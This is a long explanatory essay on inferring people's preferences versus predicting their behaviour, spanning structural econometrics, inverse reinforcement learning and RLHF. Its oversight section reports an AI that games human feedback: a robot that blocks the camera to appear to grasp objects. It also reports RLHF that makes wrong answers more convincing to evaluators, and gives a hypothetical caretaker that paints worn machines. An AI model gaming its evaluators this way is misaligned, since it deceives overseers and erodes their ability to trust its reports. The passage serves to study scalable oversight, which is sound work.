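Every method so far has depended on assumptions about payoffs, beliefs or mistakes that are hard to check. A hotel that only wants to know how many rooms it will sell next week could avoid these assumptions by training a large model on past bookings, without working out what its guests want. Forecasts, unlike inferred payoffs, are also easy to check, because the hotel can compare them with the actual bookings a week later.

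### When prediction is enough

Predicting people's choices from their past behavior works if conditions stay the same. An owner who has replaced 42% of worn machines over hundreds of periods will probably keep replacing that share while the price, the wear-out rate and the owner's wishes don't change. All the payoff functions that fit the logbook predict the same 42%, so a forecaster gains nothing by choosing between them.

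Economists can also predict behavior after a change without inferring preferences if the data contain similar changes. Rawat and Rust accept this for some effects of a policy, provided the policy has varied enough in the past. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, give the example of wages and working hours. If wages have risen and fallen for reasons unrelated to the workers, an economist can measure the effect on hours directly. Economists may need the full model when a government plans a new income tax with complicated brackets, especially if nobody has yet chosen their hours under such a tax.

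Large models are trained on data from a wider range of conditions. Suppose a model is trained on logbooks from thousands of workshops, including some where the wear-out rate is 0.6. It could learn that owners there replace 28% of worn machines, and correctly predict what our owner will do after switching to the worse supplier. But this works only if the owners are otherwise alike. If the people who buy fast-wearing machines are mostly those who lose little from a breakdown, the model will mistake a difference between owners for an effect of wear.

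### The Lucas critique

Economists had this argument in the 1970s about models of whole economies. Those models contained equations for how much households spend out of their income, or how much firms invest when taxes change. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), praised their short-term forecasts but argued that the features behind this success were "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". The models had the form

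$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is government policy, $\varepsilon$ is chance and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists changed $x$ and kept $\theta$ as it was. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises the decisions of people who had expectations about policy. When the government follows a new rule, people who understand it make different decisions, so $\theta$ changes too. The machine owner's 42% is a number of this kind. It falls to 28% when machines start to wear out faster, although the owner's wishes are the same.

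One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effects on the assumption that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments wanted to use the credit temporarily, to make firms bring their investments forward. Let $q$ be the probability that a credit starts next year if there is none now, and $p$ the probability that an existing credit continues. In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment that firms want rises, when the credit starts, in proportion to

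$$1+r+(q-p)(1-\delta)$$

where $r$ is the firm's cost of capital and $\delta$ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. Lucas used 0.14 and 0.15. If a credit is rare but permanent once it comes ($q=0$, $p=1$), the expression equals 0.29. If it comes often and never lasts ($q=1$, $p=0$), it equals 1.99, about seven times as much, because firms hurry to buy before the price goes back up. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year, the effect is about 4.5 times as large as under the permanent assumption. More data on permanent credits would not have corrected this error.

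Forecasters dealt with shifting behaviour by re-estimating their equations often, and Lucas thought they were right to do so. Re-estimating keeps short-term forecasts accurate because it adjusts the equations after each change, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know the effect of a change before making it.

Economists responded by looking for quantities that stay the same when policy changes. They call these quantities *structural*, and Galiani and Pantano define structure as "invariance to environmental changes". Whether a quantity is structural depends on the change. The machine's wear-out rate is structural if only the price rises, but not if the owner switches supplier. Economists hope that payoffs stay the same under most changes, so that they can estimate payoffs under one policy and then compute how people will behave under another.

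Lucas thought economists could predict people's responses to a new rule only if people understood it, so they could not predict responses to policies that a government makes up as it goes along. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must first tell citizens what they plan to do.

### A tax cut without a precedent

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and Rawat and Rust note that the rate has varied little. A model trained only to predict what Danes do under the high tax has almost no data to show what they would do under a low one.

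*Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) instead inferred preferences from nearly 39 million observations of Danes keeping, buying and selling cars. It also had to model the market, because if new cars become cheaper, people will pay less for used ones, which changes when owners want to sell. For each tax rate, it therefore computed a new equilibrium, in which supply matches demand again.

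The simulations showed that Denmark could raise more revenue by lowering the tax on new cars. If it also raised the tax on fuel, most citizens would be better off and carbon dioxide emissions would fall. Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash tests, which are a cheaper way to learn how safe a car is than waiting for accidents on the road.

The data do contain differences in price, for example between old and new cars. The model in effect assumes that people respond to a krone of tax as they do to any other krone, which allows it to predict what they would do under a tax rate that isn't in the data. The model fits the data well, but those data come from the high-tax system, so the good fit is only indirect evidence for the forecast.

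### The ant that lost two legs

The standard example in machine learning is the "ant", the simulated four-legged robot mentioned earlier. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine compared a program that imitated a healthy ant running forwards with one that inferred payoffs from the same kind of demonstration. They then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. The table shows average scores under the true payoff function. The scores for the healthy ant come from a separate experiment in the same paper.

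| Program | Healthy ant | Two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| imitates the demonstrations | 1,359 | −59 |
| trains on the inferred payoffs | 1,089 | 130 |
| trains on the true payoffs | 1,538 | 316 |

Imitation did better than inferring payoffs when the ant was healthy. When the ant was disabled, the imitating program sent commands suited to four working legs and failed to move forwards, while the program with the inferred payoffs learned to crawl.

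The comparison favours the second program, which could practise with the disabled body while the imitator could not. But practice requires a goal, and a copied strategy doesn't supply one. Even with practice, the program trained on the inferred payoffs scored less than half as much as one trained on the true payoffs. *f-IRL* (2020), which introduced a later method, reran the adversarial algorithm on the disabled ant and could not match the published performance. The experiment therefore shows that inferred payoffs can transfer, but not that they reliably do.

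Self-driving cars have a milder version of the problem. A program that copies good drivers has few examples of how to recover from its own small errors, because good drivers rarely get into the positions those errors lead to. Rawat and Rust cite a 2023 study by Lu and colleagues in which combining imitation with reinforcement learning resulted in 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone. In this case, the engineers could write the payoff function themselves.

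### Are people better off?

Governments usually want to know how much people gain or lose from a policy, and even a perfect forecast of behavior leaves this out. Suppose a new tax raises the price of a machine from 3 to 4. A model trained on workshops elsewhere might correctly predict that the owner will replace 30% of worn machines instead of 42%. With the owner's true payoffs, we can also calculate how much the owner loses, which is about 1.35 payoff units for someone who starts with a good machine.

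For a price change, a very good predictor comes close to supplying this figure too. If it predicts how many machines the owner would buy at every price between 3 and 4, an economist can add up the extra cost of those purchases over small price steps and get the same 1.35. However, this assumes that the owner buys machines for good reasons. A model may predict precisely how much a tax will reduce smoking, but whether smokers gain or lose depends on whether they smoked because they wanted to or because they couldn't stop.

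A method can predict choices well and still infer payoffs poorly. econirl's *Bus engine replacement* (2026), a benchmark from a software package for both fields' methods, simulates 500 buses over 80 periods with known costs. It measures how far each method's predicted choice probabilities are from the true ones. It also measures how much value an owner would lose by following a strategy based on what the method learned, both under the original conditions and after a change in how mileage accumulates.

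| Method | Error in choice probabilities | Value lost, original conditions | Value lost, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nested fixed point | 0.0075 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| GLADIUS | 0.0095 | 0.0773 | 0.0631 |
| adversarial | 0.0528 | 0.0251 | 0.0140 |

GLADIUS predicted choices almost as well as Rust's nested fixed point algorithm but lost about a hundred times as much value. The adversarial method predicted choices much less accurately than GLADIUS but lost less value, so ranking the methods by their predictions alone would put these two in the wrong order. Rust's algorithm had an advantage because it was given the correct formula for the costs, which nobody knows for a real bus company. The benchmark is also small, with three repetitions of one problem, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

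### Testing structural predictions in the field

The best evidence that inferred payoffs can predict responses to new conditions comes from experiments. Researchers estimate a model using only the control group, which doesn't experience the new policy, then predict what the treatment group will do.

Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin did this in 2006 with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. Families in the control group received no payment, but their children gave up wages if they went to school. Because those wages varied, the researchers could infer how families weighed money against schooling. A payment for attending school works much like a fall in the wage a child could earn, so they could also forecast its effect. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, judges the forecasts reasonably accurate. Rawat and Rust report that the model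 in Lee, Sudhir and Wang's 2026 study of people reading fiction in instalments also successfully predicted how a treatment group would change its behaviour.

In two other cases, a firm tried a model's recommendation. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair studied contact-lens salespeople whose commission stopped rising above a ceiling. They found with their model that the best salespeople eased off once they reached it. The company removed the ceiling and lowered the sales quota, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. Rust and Sungjin Cho advised a car rental company to keep its cars for longer and rent out the older ones at a discount. In a controlled experiment, profits rose by more than the model had predicted. The company then went back to its old policy. Rust finds this puzzling, though a conglomerate had just bought the company and the rental company's executives were worried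 about their jobs.

Rust selected these successes, and in 2014 he still thought it was unsettled whether structural models had made policy forecasts much more reliable. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, point out a statistical objection to setting data aside for a test, which is that an ideal Bayesian would use all the data for estimation. They still defend holding data out because real researchers try many models, and someone who has already seen the treatment group's results can keep adjusting a model until it "predicts" them.

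### Models trained on human choices

Predictive models have become much more powerful since these studies. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of the large language model Llama 3.1 trained on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story, added a third option to a two-option task, or tested it on a kind of reasoning absent from its training. These results are evidence that a predictive model can handle conditions somewhat different from those in its data.

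Critics doubt that Centaur chooses the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, when most people manage about seven. Researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to pick one particular option, and Centaur often went on predicting what people had chosen under the original instructions. Namazova and colleagues noticed that Centaur is normally given a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. When it had to produce a series of choices by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. All three criticisms concern conditions unlike those in the training data.

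Chess is a cleaner case because everybody knows what the players want. Maia, which Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, has a network like AlphaZero's but learns to predict human moves instead of to win. They trained nine versions, one for each level of skill, on 12 million online games each. At best, Maia predicted 52% of moves correctly, while Stockfish, which looks for the strongest move, matched about 40% at most. A coach can therefore use Maia to predict which blunders a player of a given level is likely to make. But to recognise them as blunders, the coach must know that the player wants to win and have a strong program to evaluate the position. For a decision such as when to retire, there is no agreed payoff and no comparable program to evaluate the options.

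A predictor might still learn the underlying structure, even if it is trained only to predict. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in settings where they knew the structure. In 2024 they trained a model on taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but when they closed 1% of the streets, its success rate fell to about two thirds. The street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. In 2025 they trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. The law of gravity implied by its answers was not Newton's, and it differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

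These results are consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues that capable agents must contain a model of their environment. The theorem covers agents that can reach many different goals, and a program can predict the next step of familiar journeys without that ability. The experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the right structure, but they used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so they don't rule out that large predictors can learn it.

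Nobody can observe what real customers would have bought at a price the shop never charged, but researchers can at least check whether a model predicts the right direction of change. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tests whether sales forecasts fall when a price rises by 10%. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) runs a similar test on models that combine a general-purpose predictor with a structural model of choice. When the researchers held the predictor's output fixed, so that only the structural part could respond, a 10% rise in an option's cost reduced its predicted share in all 14 cases. When they let the predictor respond too, the amount that travellers seemed willing to pay to save time drifted from the structural estimate, typically by 10 to 38% at one of the settings tested, and in some cases by more than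 1,000% for the worst-affected tenth of observations.

A little data from the new conditions can make up for a lot of missing structure. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2026) uses a sample of human choices to correct choices simulated by language models. In a field experiment across several regions, the method estimated an effect of −65 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) using human data from 10% of the regions, compared with −60 in the full experiment. With human data from the first day only, the estimate was −24. A company that can run a small trial may therefore not need to infer anyone's payoffs to predict the result of a large one. But Denmark can't easily test a car tax on a tenth of the country, because people would buy their cars wherever the tax was lower.

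### When the structural model is wrong

A structural model avoids the predictor's problem only if its payoffs are the right ones. After the switch to the worse supplier, the rival payoffs for the machine predict a replacement rate of 43% instead of the true 28%. A program that had memorised the old logbook would do about as badly, predicting 42%. Both have the old wear-out rate built in, with no sign that it is there. The structural model may be even more misleading, because it also produces an estimate of the owner's welfare. An owner who starts with a good machine loses about 2.8 payoff units from the switch, but the rival payoffs imply a gain of 0.2.

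Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose makers infer drivers' payoffs from city traffic. If they fail to separate what drivers want from how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in town and badly in the country, just as a car that only imitated drivers would. Tran, Bui and Mai find the same weakness in research on travel in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026). Many methods reproduce the routes people take, but there is still little evidence of how well they predict responses to actual interventions or transfer to other road networks.

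Correct payoffs can also go out of date, because a policy may change what people want. Rust found that many Americans who become disabled wait a long time before applying for benefits, which can be explained in a model by including the shame of claiming them. The Reagan administration audited large numbers of people on disability benefits and suggested that many were impostors. Applications then fell so sharply that Rust could explain the full drop with his models only if the shame had increased. An economist who had estimated the payoffs perfectly before the campaign would still have predicted too many applications after it.

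## Can machine learning supply the missing structure without human guidance?

How well a structural model predicts depends largely on choices an economist makes before any computation, such as the payoff formula and the assumption about beliefs. Rust doubts that machine learning can make these choices by itself. He argues that useful advice requires knowing the structure of the decision problem, that behaviour doesn't determine this structure, and that no algorithm he knew of in 2018 could build an adequate model unaided. He links this last limitation to *abduction*, the process by which people form simple, imperfect models of the world, and calls it an unsolved puzzle.

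In *Machine learning and structural econometrics*, Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2020) expected machine learning to extend the range of questions structural economists can study. But they thought it unlikely, "for the foreseeable future", to replace human creativity and knowledge in building models, particularly models for counterfactual prediction.

Imitation and trial and error can work without this structure. But people who want advice about a career or retirement rarely have a suitable role model or the chance to practise, so somebody has to work out what problem they face.

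The rest of the argument combines a mathematical fact with a claim about technology. The fact is that behaviour alone can never determine the structure, however good machines become. The claim concerns whether an algorithm can build an adequate model unaided, which depends on the algorithm, and algorithms have changed a great deal since 2018.

### What no learner can do

Suppose two structures, $S_1$ and $S_2$, imply exactly the same behaviour. By Bayes' rule, a learner who has seen data $D$ should compare them as follows:

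$$\frac{P(S_1|D)}{P(S_2|D)}=\frac{P(D|S_1)}{P(D|S_2)}\times\frac{P(S_1)}{P(S_2)}$$

Both structures make the data equally likely, so the first fraction on the right equals 1 and the learner ends with the same odds it started with. If the learner initially considers the true payoffs for the machine twice as likely as the rival ones, the odds will still be two to one after a million periods of logbook data.

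This applies to every learner. An economist who has only the logbook can't tell the two payoff functions apart either. The mathematics therefore shows that an observer needs information from outside the logbook, but not that a person has to supply it. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust say that observers have to impose strong prior assumptions about payoffs and beliefs, which leaves open where those assumptions come from.

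A more capable learner can still make better use of the data. It can search for rival explanations that a human analyst would miss, check which predictions they share, and work out which further observation would distinguish between them.

### ARC-AGI-3 and models of unfamiliar worlds

Rawat and Rust also see building an accurate model of an environment from limited data as a deep, unresolved problem. They see promise in *theory-based reinforcement learning*, which Momchil Tomov and colleagues studied in 2023. Such a program keeps a theory of how its world works, revises it as evidence comes in, and uses it to simulate the results of possible plans. An earlier program by Pedro Tsividis and colleagues learned 90 simple video games about as quickly as people do, within minutes of play. Its programmers had supplied a language for writing theories about games, with kinds of objects, rules for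 what happens when they touch, and conditions for winning, so the program had to choose among theories it could already express.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark from March 2026 that tests the same ability without supplying such a language. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each environment has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To rule out lucky wins, the designers checked that a million random moves did not complete any level after the first. People can solve all the environments, but in March the leading AI models scored below 1%.

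Scores rose quickly after that. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 reached almost 100% on 2 September, a month after Rawat and Rust's survey. GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November, and by then models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%.

The setup makes a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 on the standard setup.

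GPT-6 Astra built explicit models of these worlds. It wrote compact notes in its own shorthand about where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it wrote one program to find routes, another to model the guards' movements, and a third to compare its predictions with what happened. On 96% of levels it needed fewer moves than the median person who completed them.

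Rust's 2018 observation therefore no longer holds for all algorithms. A machine can now build an adequate model of an unfamiliar environment, including its goal, without anyone explaining it. This also weakens the simulator circle, since such a machine can practise in its own model.

But in ARC-AGI-3 the machine is working out the goal of its own task. It can try any move, and the game shows when a level is complete, which confirms a correct guess about the goal. An observer with the owner's logbook can't make the owner's choices and never receives such a signal. The designers also built the environments from concepts that people share, such as gravity and objects that pursue goals, so the right theory comes naturally to people.

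ARC Prize notes that the environments are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. In a deterministic game, a player needs to see what a key does in a given situation only once to know what it will do there. By contrast, estimating the machine's wear-out rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 attempts to keep a good machine. That much repetition is feasible with machines but not with a decision like retirement, which few people make more than once.

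### Programs that model other decision makers

Researchers have also automated the search for models of people and animals. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write short programs that predict an individual's next choice. Their system scores each program by how well it predicts, keeps the best ones, and prompts the language model to improve them. The data came from a standard task in which humans, rats and fruit flies learn from experience which option brings a reward. For each species, Castro and colleagues found programs that predicted behaviour better than the best models scientists had written.

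In this task, however, the experimenters choose the rewards and assume that the participants want them, so the search discovers only how an individual turns experience into choices, which is part of the planner. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a system called DataDIVER that also looks for models of learning. These results show that machines can write good hypotheses about another agent's mind, but not that they can find out what an agent wants when nobody has fixed it in advance.

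An automated search for good predictions can also produce observationally equivalent explanations, which are different programs whose behaviour is indistinguishable. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) calls this a key challenge. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which applies a similar search to repeated rock-paper-scissors, warns that programs selected for prediction may not match the real causes of behaviour.

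*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) adds two safeguards, one that rejects models with an implausible structure and another that removes redundant parameters. The resulting models predicted about as well as specialised ones on three tasks. Without structural checks, the models tended to violate known constraints on behaviour. The checks make the search more reliable by adding knowledge about what a sensible model looks like.

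Removing a redundant parameter makes the remaining ones identifiable, but the values inferred for them can be wrong. Suppose such a program has the logbook of the owner who replaces 42% of worn machines and 6.5% of good ones, but not the two costs or the wear-out rate the owner believes in. Every believed rate fits the logbook with some pair of costs, so one of these three numbers is redundant. The program could remove the believed rate by setting it to zero. It would then infer costs of 2.67 for a replacement and 0.67 for a worn machine, which fit the logbook perfectly, but its model would describe an owner who thinks machines never wear out.

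AI systems can now also do much of an economist's routine work. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that turns an economist's intuitions into experiments that a computer can run. A 2024 system by Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton proposes the causal hypotheses itself, then tests them on simulated people and estimates the effects. In its simulated auctions, the final prices closely matched the predictions of auction theory. But the simulated people were language models, so the results apply to real bidders only if the models behave like them.

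*Economic World Model* (2026) proposes giving AI agents an internal model of how an economy changes in response to everyone's decisions. It finds that learning these changes from data alone "remains difficult", and therefore uses models grounded in economic theory. The difficulty arises even though the environment is the easier part of the structure to learn. The obvious alternative to a better search for a particular person's payoffs is to ask that person about them.

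### Questionnaires

MaxFi, the retirement planning program, relies on its customers' answers and tries to match the spending profile they describe as closely as their income and savings allow. Rust reports that customers can also change assumptions, such as those about taxes or future pension benefits, and see how the plan changes. They can then revise an answer if they don't like its consequences.

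Laurence Kotlikoff, who developed the program, has also helped to show how unreliable such answers can be. In a study published in 2001, he, Stephen Johnson and William Samuelson asked people how much they would spend and save under hypothetical conditions, and found that many could not make coherent and consistent decisions. If someone's answers contradict each other, no payoff function can explain them all without a model of mistakes.

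Economists also guided MaxFi by deciding which questions matter. Language models can now do some of this work, so an expert no longer has to write the questions, though a person still has to answer them. In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues had language models interview people about their preferences in three areas, including moral questions and which articles they would like to read. The answers were often more informative than instructions or examples that people wrote themselves. The interviews also raised considerations that people hadn't thought of beforehand.

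### Comparing two clips

People often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. Rawat and Rust quote a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which points out that it is unclear what payoff function would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a payoff function $\hat r$ with the softmax rule:

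$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{\exp\sum\hat r(\text{clip 1})}{\exp\sum\hat r(\text{clip 1})+\exp\sum\hat r(\text{clip 2})}$$

Each sum is the total payoff in a clip. Reinforcement learning trained a strategy on the fitted payoff function while people compared more clips. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips without anyone having written a payoff function for them.

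Asking people to compare clips of behaviour can supply information that no logbook contains. The logbook shows which actions the owner chooses when the machine is worn and when it is good. It never shows a choice between having a worn machine and having a good one, because the owner can't pick the current state, so behaviour leaves one number per state unknown. People can make that comparison when they see a clip of someone keeping a good machine and a clip of someone keeping a worn one. If they judge clips by the payoffs in them, enough comparisons identify all the payoffs up to a constant, given the usual convention about scale.

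The method became the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on people's rankings of alternative answers. Anthropic introduced a method the same year that requires less human judgement per comparison, because a language model compares the answers using principles that people wrote. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the strategy to fit the comparisons without first training a separate payoff function. People still provide the guidance in all these methods, as principles or as comparisons.

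### Answers are behaviour too

Answering a question is itself an action, so an observer needs a model of how people get from wants and beliefs to answers. In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan set out a common framework that treats each comparison, demonstration or correction as a choice from a set of options. Asking questions can make the inverse problem easier, but the observer must still infer wants and beliefs from the answers.

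One difficulty is that people may judge a clip by more than what happens in it. Suppose the machine's owner compares one-period clips. The table gives each clip's payoff and how much worse its action is than the best action in the same state, taking the future into account.

| Clip | Payoff in the clip | Loss relative to the best action |
|---|---|---|
| keep a good machine | 0 | 0 |
| replace a good machine | −3 | −2.54 |
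| keep a worn machine | −1 | −0.29 |
| replace a worn machine | −3 | 0 |

An owner who considers only the clip prefers keeping a worn machine to replacing it by a margin of 2, while an owner who looks ahead prefers replacing it by 0.29. In 2022 Bradley Knox and colleagues found that assuming people look ahead described their comparisons in a simple delivery game better than assuming they consider only the clip.

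A program that wrongly treats these losses as payoffs would recommend the right strategy at first, because the losses equal the true payoffs plus one of the loans that leave behaviour unchanged. But if the wear-out rate rises to 0.6, the program would still recommend replacing worn machines, even though keeping them would then be better. Misreading the answers therefore brings back the ambiguity that the comparisons had removed.

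Evaluators can also misjudge what they see. When OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. It appeared to be grasping the object, so the evaluators approved.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré (2025), proposes interpreting such feedback with a model of what evaluators believe. In a simple version, an evaluator sees an observation $o$, such as a video, and assigns a probability $B(\xi|o)$ to each possible course of events $\xi$. If $G(\xi)$ is how good those events really are for the evaluator, the feedback depends on

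$$G_B(o)=\sum_{\xi}B(\xi|o)\,G(\xi)$$

Unlimited comparisons of observations can at best reveal $G_B$, apart from a constant. To recover $G$, the program also has to know $B$.

Suppose an AI caretaker looks after the machine and sends the owner photographs. The owner is certain that a dull machine is worn, and 90% sure that a shiny one is good. If a good machine is worth 2 more than a worn one to the owner, the owner will rate a photograph of a shiny machine 1.8 higher than one of a dull machine. A program that ignores the owner's beliefs will assign the value of 1.8 to shininess itself, and may paint worn machines instead of replacing them. A program that uses the correct figure of 90% can divide 1.8 by 0.9 and recover the true difference of 2. But if it wrongly uses 60%, it will infer a difference of 3.

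Even a correct model of beliefs may not be enough. If every photograph left the owner equally sure, the ratings would never vary, and a program could infer nothing from them about the value of a good machine. Lang and Forré work out when such ambiguity remains. They also show that, under certain conditions, a program can use a flexible model that covers many possible beliefs, including the evaluator's. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model adapted to mimic evaluators, but call this proposal preliminary.

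The problem affects language models as well as robots. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a language model's answers from before and after it was trained on human feedback. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming tasks. More feedback of the same kind would reward the same errors, because it would come from people with the same false beliefs.

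### Experiments that the machine chooses

A machine can reduce its reliance on human answers by choosing what to observe. Christiano and colleagues' program did this in a small way by asking about pairs of clips on which several fitted payoff functions disagreed, though this sometimes made the results worse. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied a learner that can place someone in environments of its choice and watch what they do. If the learner can set any transition probabilities, it can learn the payoffs as fully as theory allows with few experiments. This result assumes that the person knows the transition probabilities in each environment and behaves optimally.

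Such experiments can distinguish between the owners who never replace a worn machine. Anna loses work worth 2 whenever she replaces one, Ben thinks good machines wear out 60% of the time, Clara is impatient, and David ignores later periods. Suppose a program offers each of them an ordinary new machine at various prices, and then a machine guaranteed never to wear out. The table shows the highest price each would pay.

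| Owner | Ordinary new machine | Machine that never wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2.21 | 8 |
| Ben | 2.41 | 10 |
| Clara | 2.59 | 3.33 |
| David | 1 | 1 |

Anna, Ben and Clara would pay similar prices for an ordinary machine, and these prices do little to explain why they keep their worn machines. The guarantee makes Ben's belief about wear irrelevant, so the price he would pay rises the most. If the program already knows that a worn machine costs 1 per period and that the discount factor is 0.9, it can calculate Anna's lost work and Ben's belief exactly. If it doesn't know the discount factor, it needs a third offer, such as a choice between money now and more money later.

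A machine learning system could plan this series of offers without human help, but it would still need permission to make them, money to honour them and owners who trust the guarantee. Asking Ben how often he expects machines to wear out would be much cheaper, but it would only work if his answer is reliable.

David's prices show that he gives later periods no weight. The no-free-lunch result implies that further offers cannot show whether this is a mistake without an assumption about his planner. An adviser could ask David about his plans, but would then have to decide whether to trust his answer or his behaviour.

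### What language models already know

The missing information is often ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that a new machine costs the same whatever the state of the old one. Language models are trained on price lists, repair manuals and complaints about breakdowns, so they could plausibly supply such assumptions without an economist. Texts also contain people's own explanations of what they wanted and expected, which records of choices lack.

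In terms of Bayes' rule, this knowledge changes the odds a learner starts with, so the result can be only as good as those odds. Suppose the language model has no price list and must guess the replacement cost. If it guesses 3.5 instead of the true 3, the inferred cost of a worn machine rises from 1 to 1.5, and the believed wear-out rate rises from 20% to 49%. A longer logbook would not reduce these errors.

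The evidence on how good the starting odds are is mixed. *Agentic Economic Modeling* also reports a large study in which people chose between products with different features. Adding a language model's simulated choices without correction made the estimates of demand less accurate. Correcting the simulated choices with 10% of the human data improved the estimates, so the language model's knowledge was useful, but only after it was corrected against real choices. *Toward an automated science of the mind* adds that searches guided by language models inherit the biases of the models' training data.

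General knowledge is also more informative about typical people than about a particular person. Rust raised this problem in 2018, when he asked how an algorithm could determine whether two people's decision problems are similar enough for the same advice to suit both. As evidence that pooling information across people can work, he mentioned Stitch Fix, a clothing company that learns from the feedback of customers with similar tastes. Pooling is harder for retirement planning, where people differ in their health, their beliefs about their jobs and how much they like working. A language model may supply the usual price of a new machine, but it can't account for the work worth 2 that Anna loses while she sets one up unless she mentions it.

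Such a system uses knowledge from texts that people wrote, but it can analyse a particular owner without the supervision Rust thought necessary. Whether it works "without human guidance" therefore depends on whether the texts count as guidance. Rust's claim that a machine needs evidence or assumptions beyond the recorded behaviour holds up better than his claim that an economist must supply them. Machines can increasingly find such evidence and assumptions for themselves, but the assumptions they find may be wrong.

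### Neural networks inside economic models

Many economists now combine machine learning with structure. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, describe the two as complements and use an experiment by a South African lender as an illustration. The lender offered short-term loans at randomly chosen interest rates. The data cover 40,507 people and 46 different rates, and show who applied. Finding the rate that brings in the most revenue looks easy for machine learning, because there is one input, one outcome and no hidden reason why some people received higher rates.

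Farrell and colleagues first fitted a *random forest*, which averages many simple decision trees. It predicted the same share of applicants at every rate above the highest one in the data. According to this model, the lender could always earn more by charging more, so the best interest rate was infinite. Their neural network fitted the data about as well as a standard economic model, but predicted very different demand outside the range of the data. The economic model used the softmax rule for two options:

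$$P(\text{apply})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\{-(\theta_1+\theta_2 r)\}}$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are numbers to estimate. Since $\theta_2$ is negative, demand falls towards zero as the rate rises, and the best rate is finite.

In the combined method, a neural network learns how $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ depend on a customer's characteristics, while the formula determines how the interest rate affects demand. The lender can then calculate a different rate for each kind of customer. With a purely structural model, the researchers would have had to guess how customers differ.

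Farrell and colleagues conclude that machine learning can't learn structure from finite data. Their example shows this only for methods that have no information about loans beyond the 40,507 records. A machine might still have chosen the formula, since a language model trained on economics textbooks can supply the rule that demand falls when prices rise. The example also doesn't show that the formula is right. The economic model gives a sensible answer at an interest rate of 200%, but the data can't confirm it, because extrapolation depends on assumptions whether a person or a machine makes them.

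*Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data* (Qian and Yu, 2026) uses a similar combination to infer another person's payoffs. It analyses experiments in which people act as buyers and sellers, posting prices and trading as soon as two prices meet. The organisers of such experiments usually tell buyers what each unit is worth to them, so researchers can compare the inferred valuation with the true one.

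Qian and Yu's program first learns a model of how bids and asks develop, using data from more than 9,000 trading sessions. This model serves as both a simulator and the buyers' beliefs about the market. The program then uses reinforcement learning to train a bidding strategy for buyers with many different valuations, and searches for the valuations that best explain the bids of real people. It inferred these valuations considerably more accurately than earlier methods.

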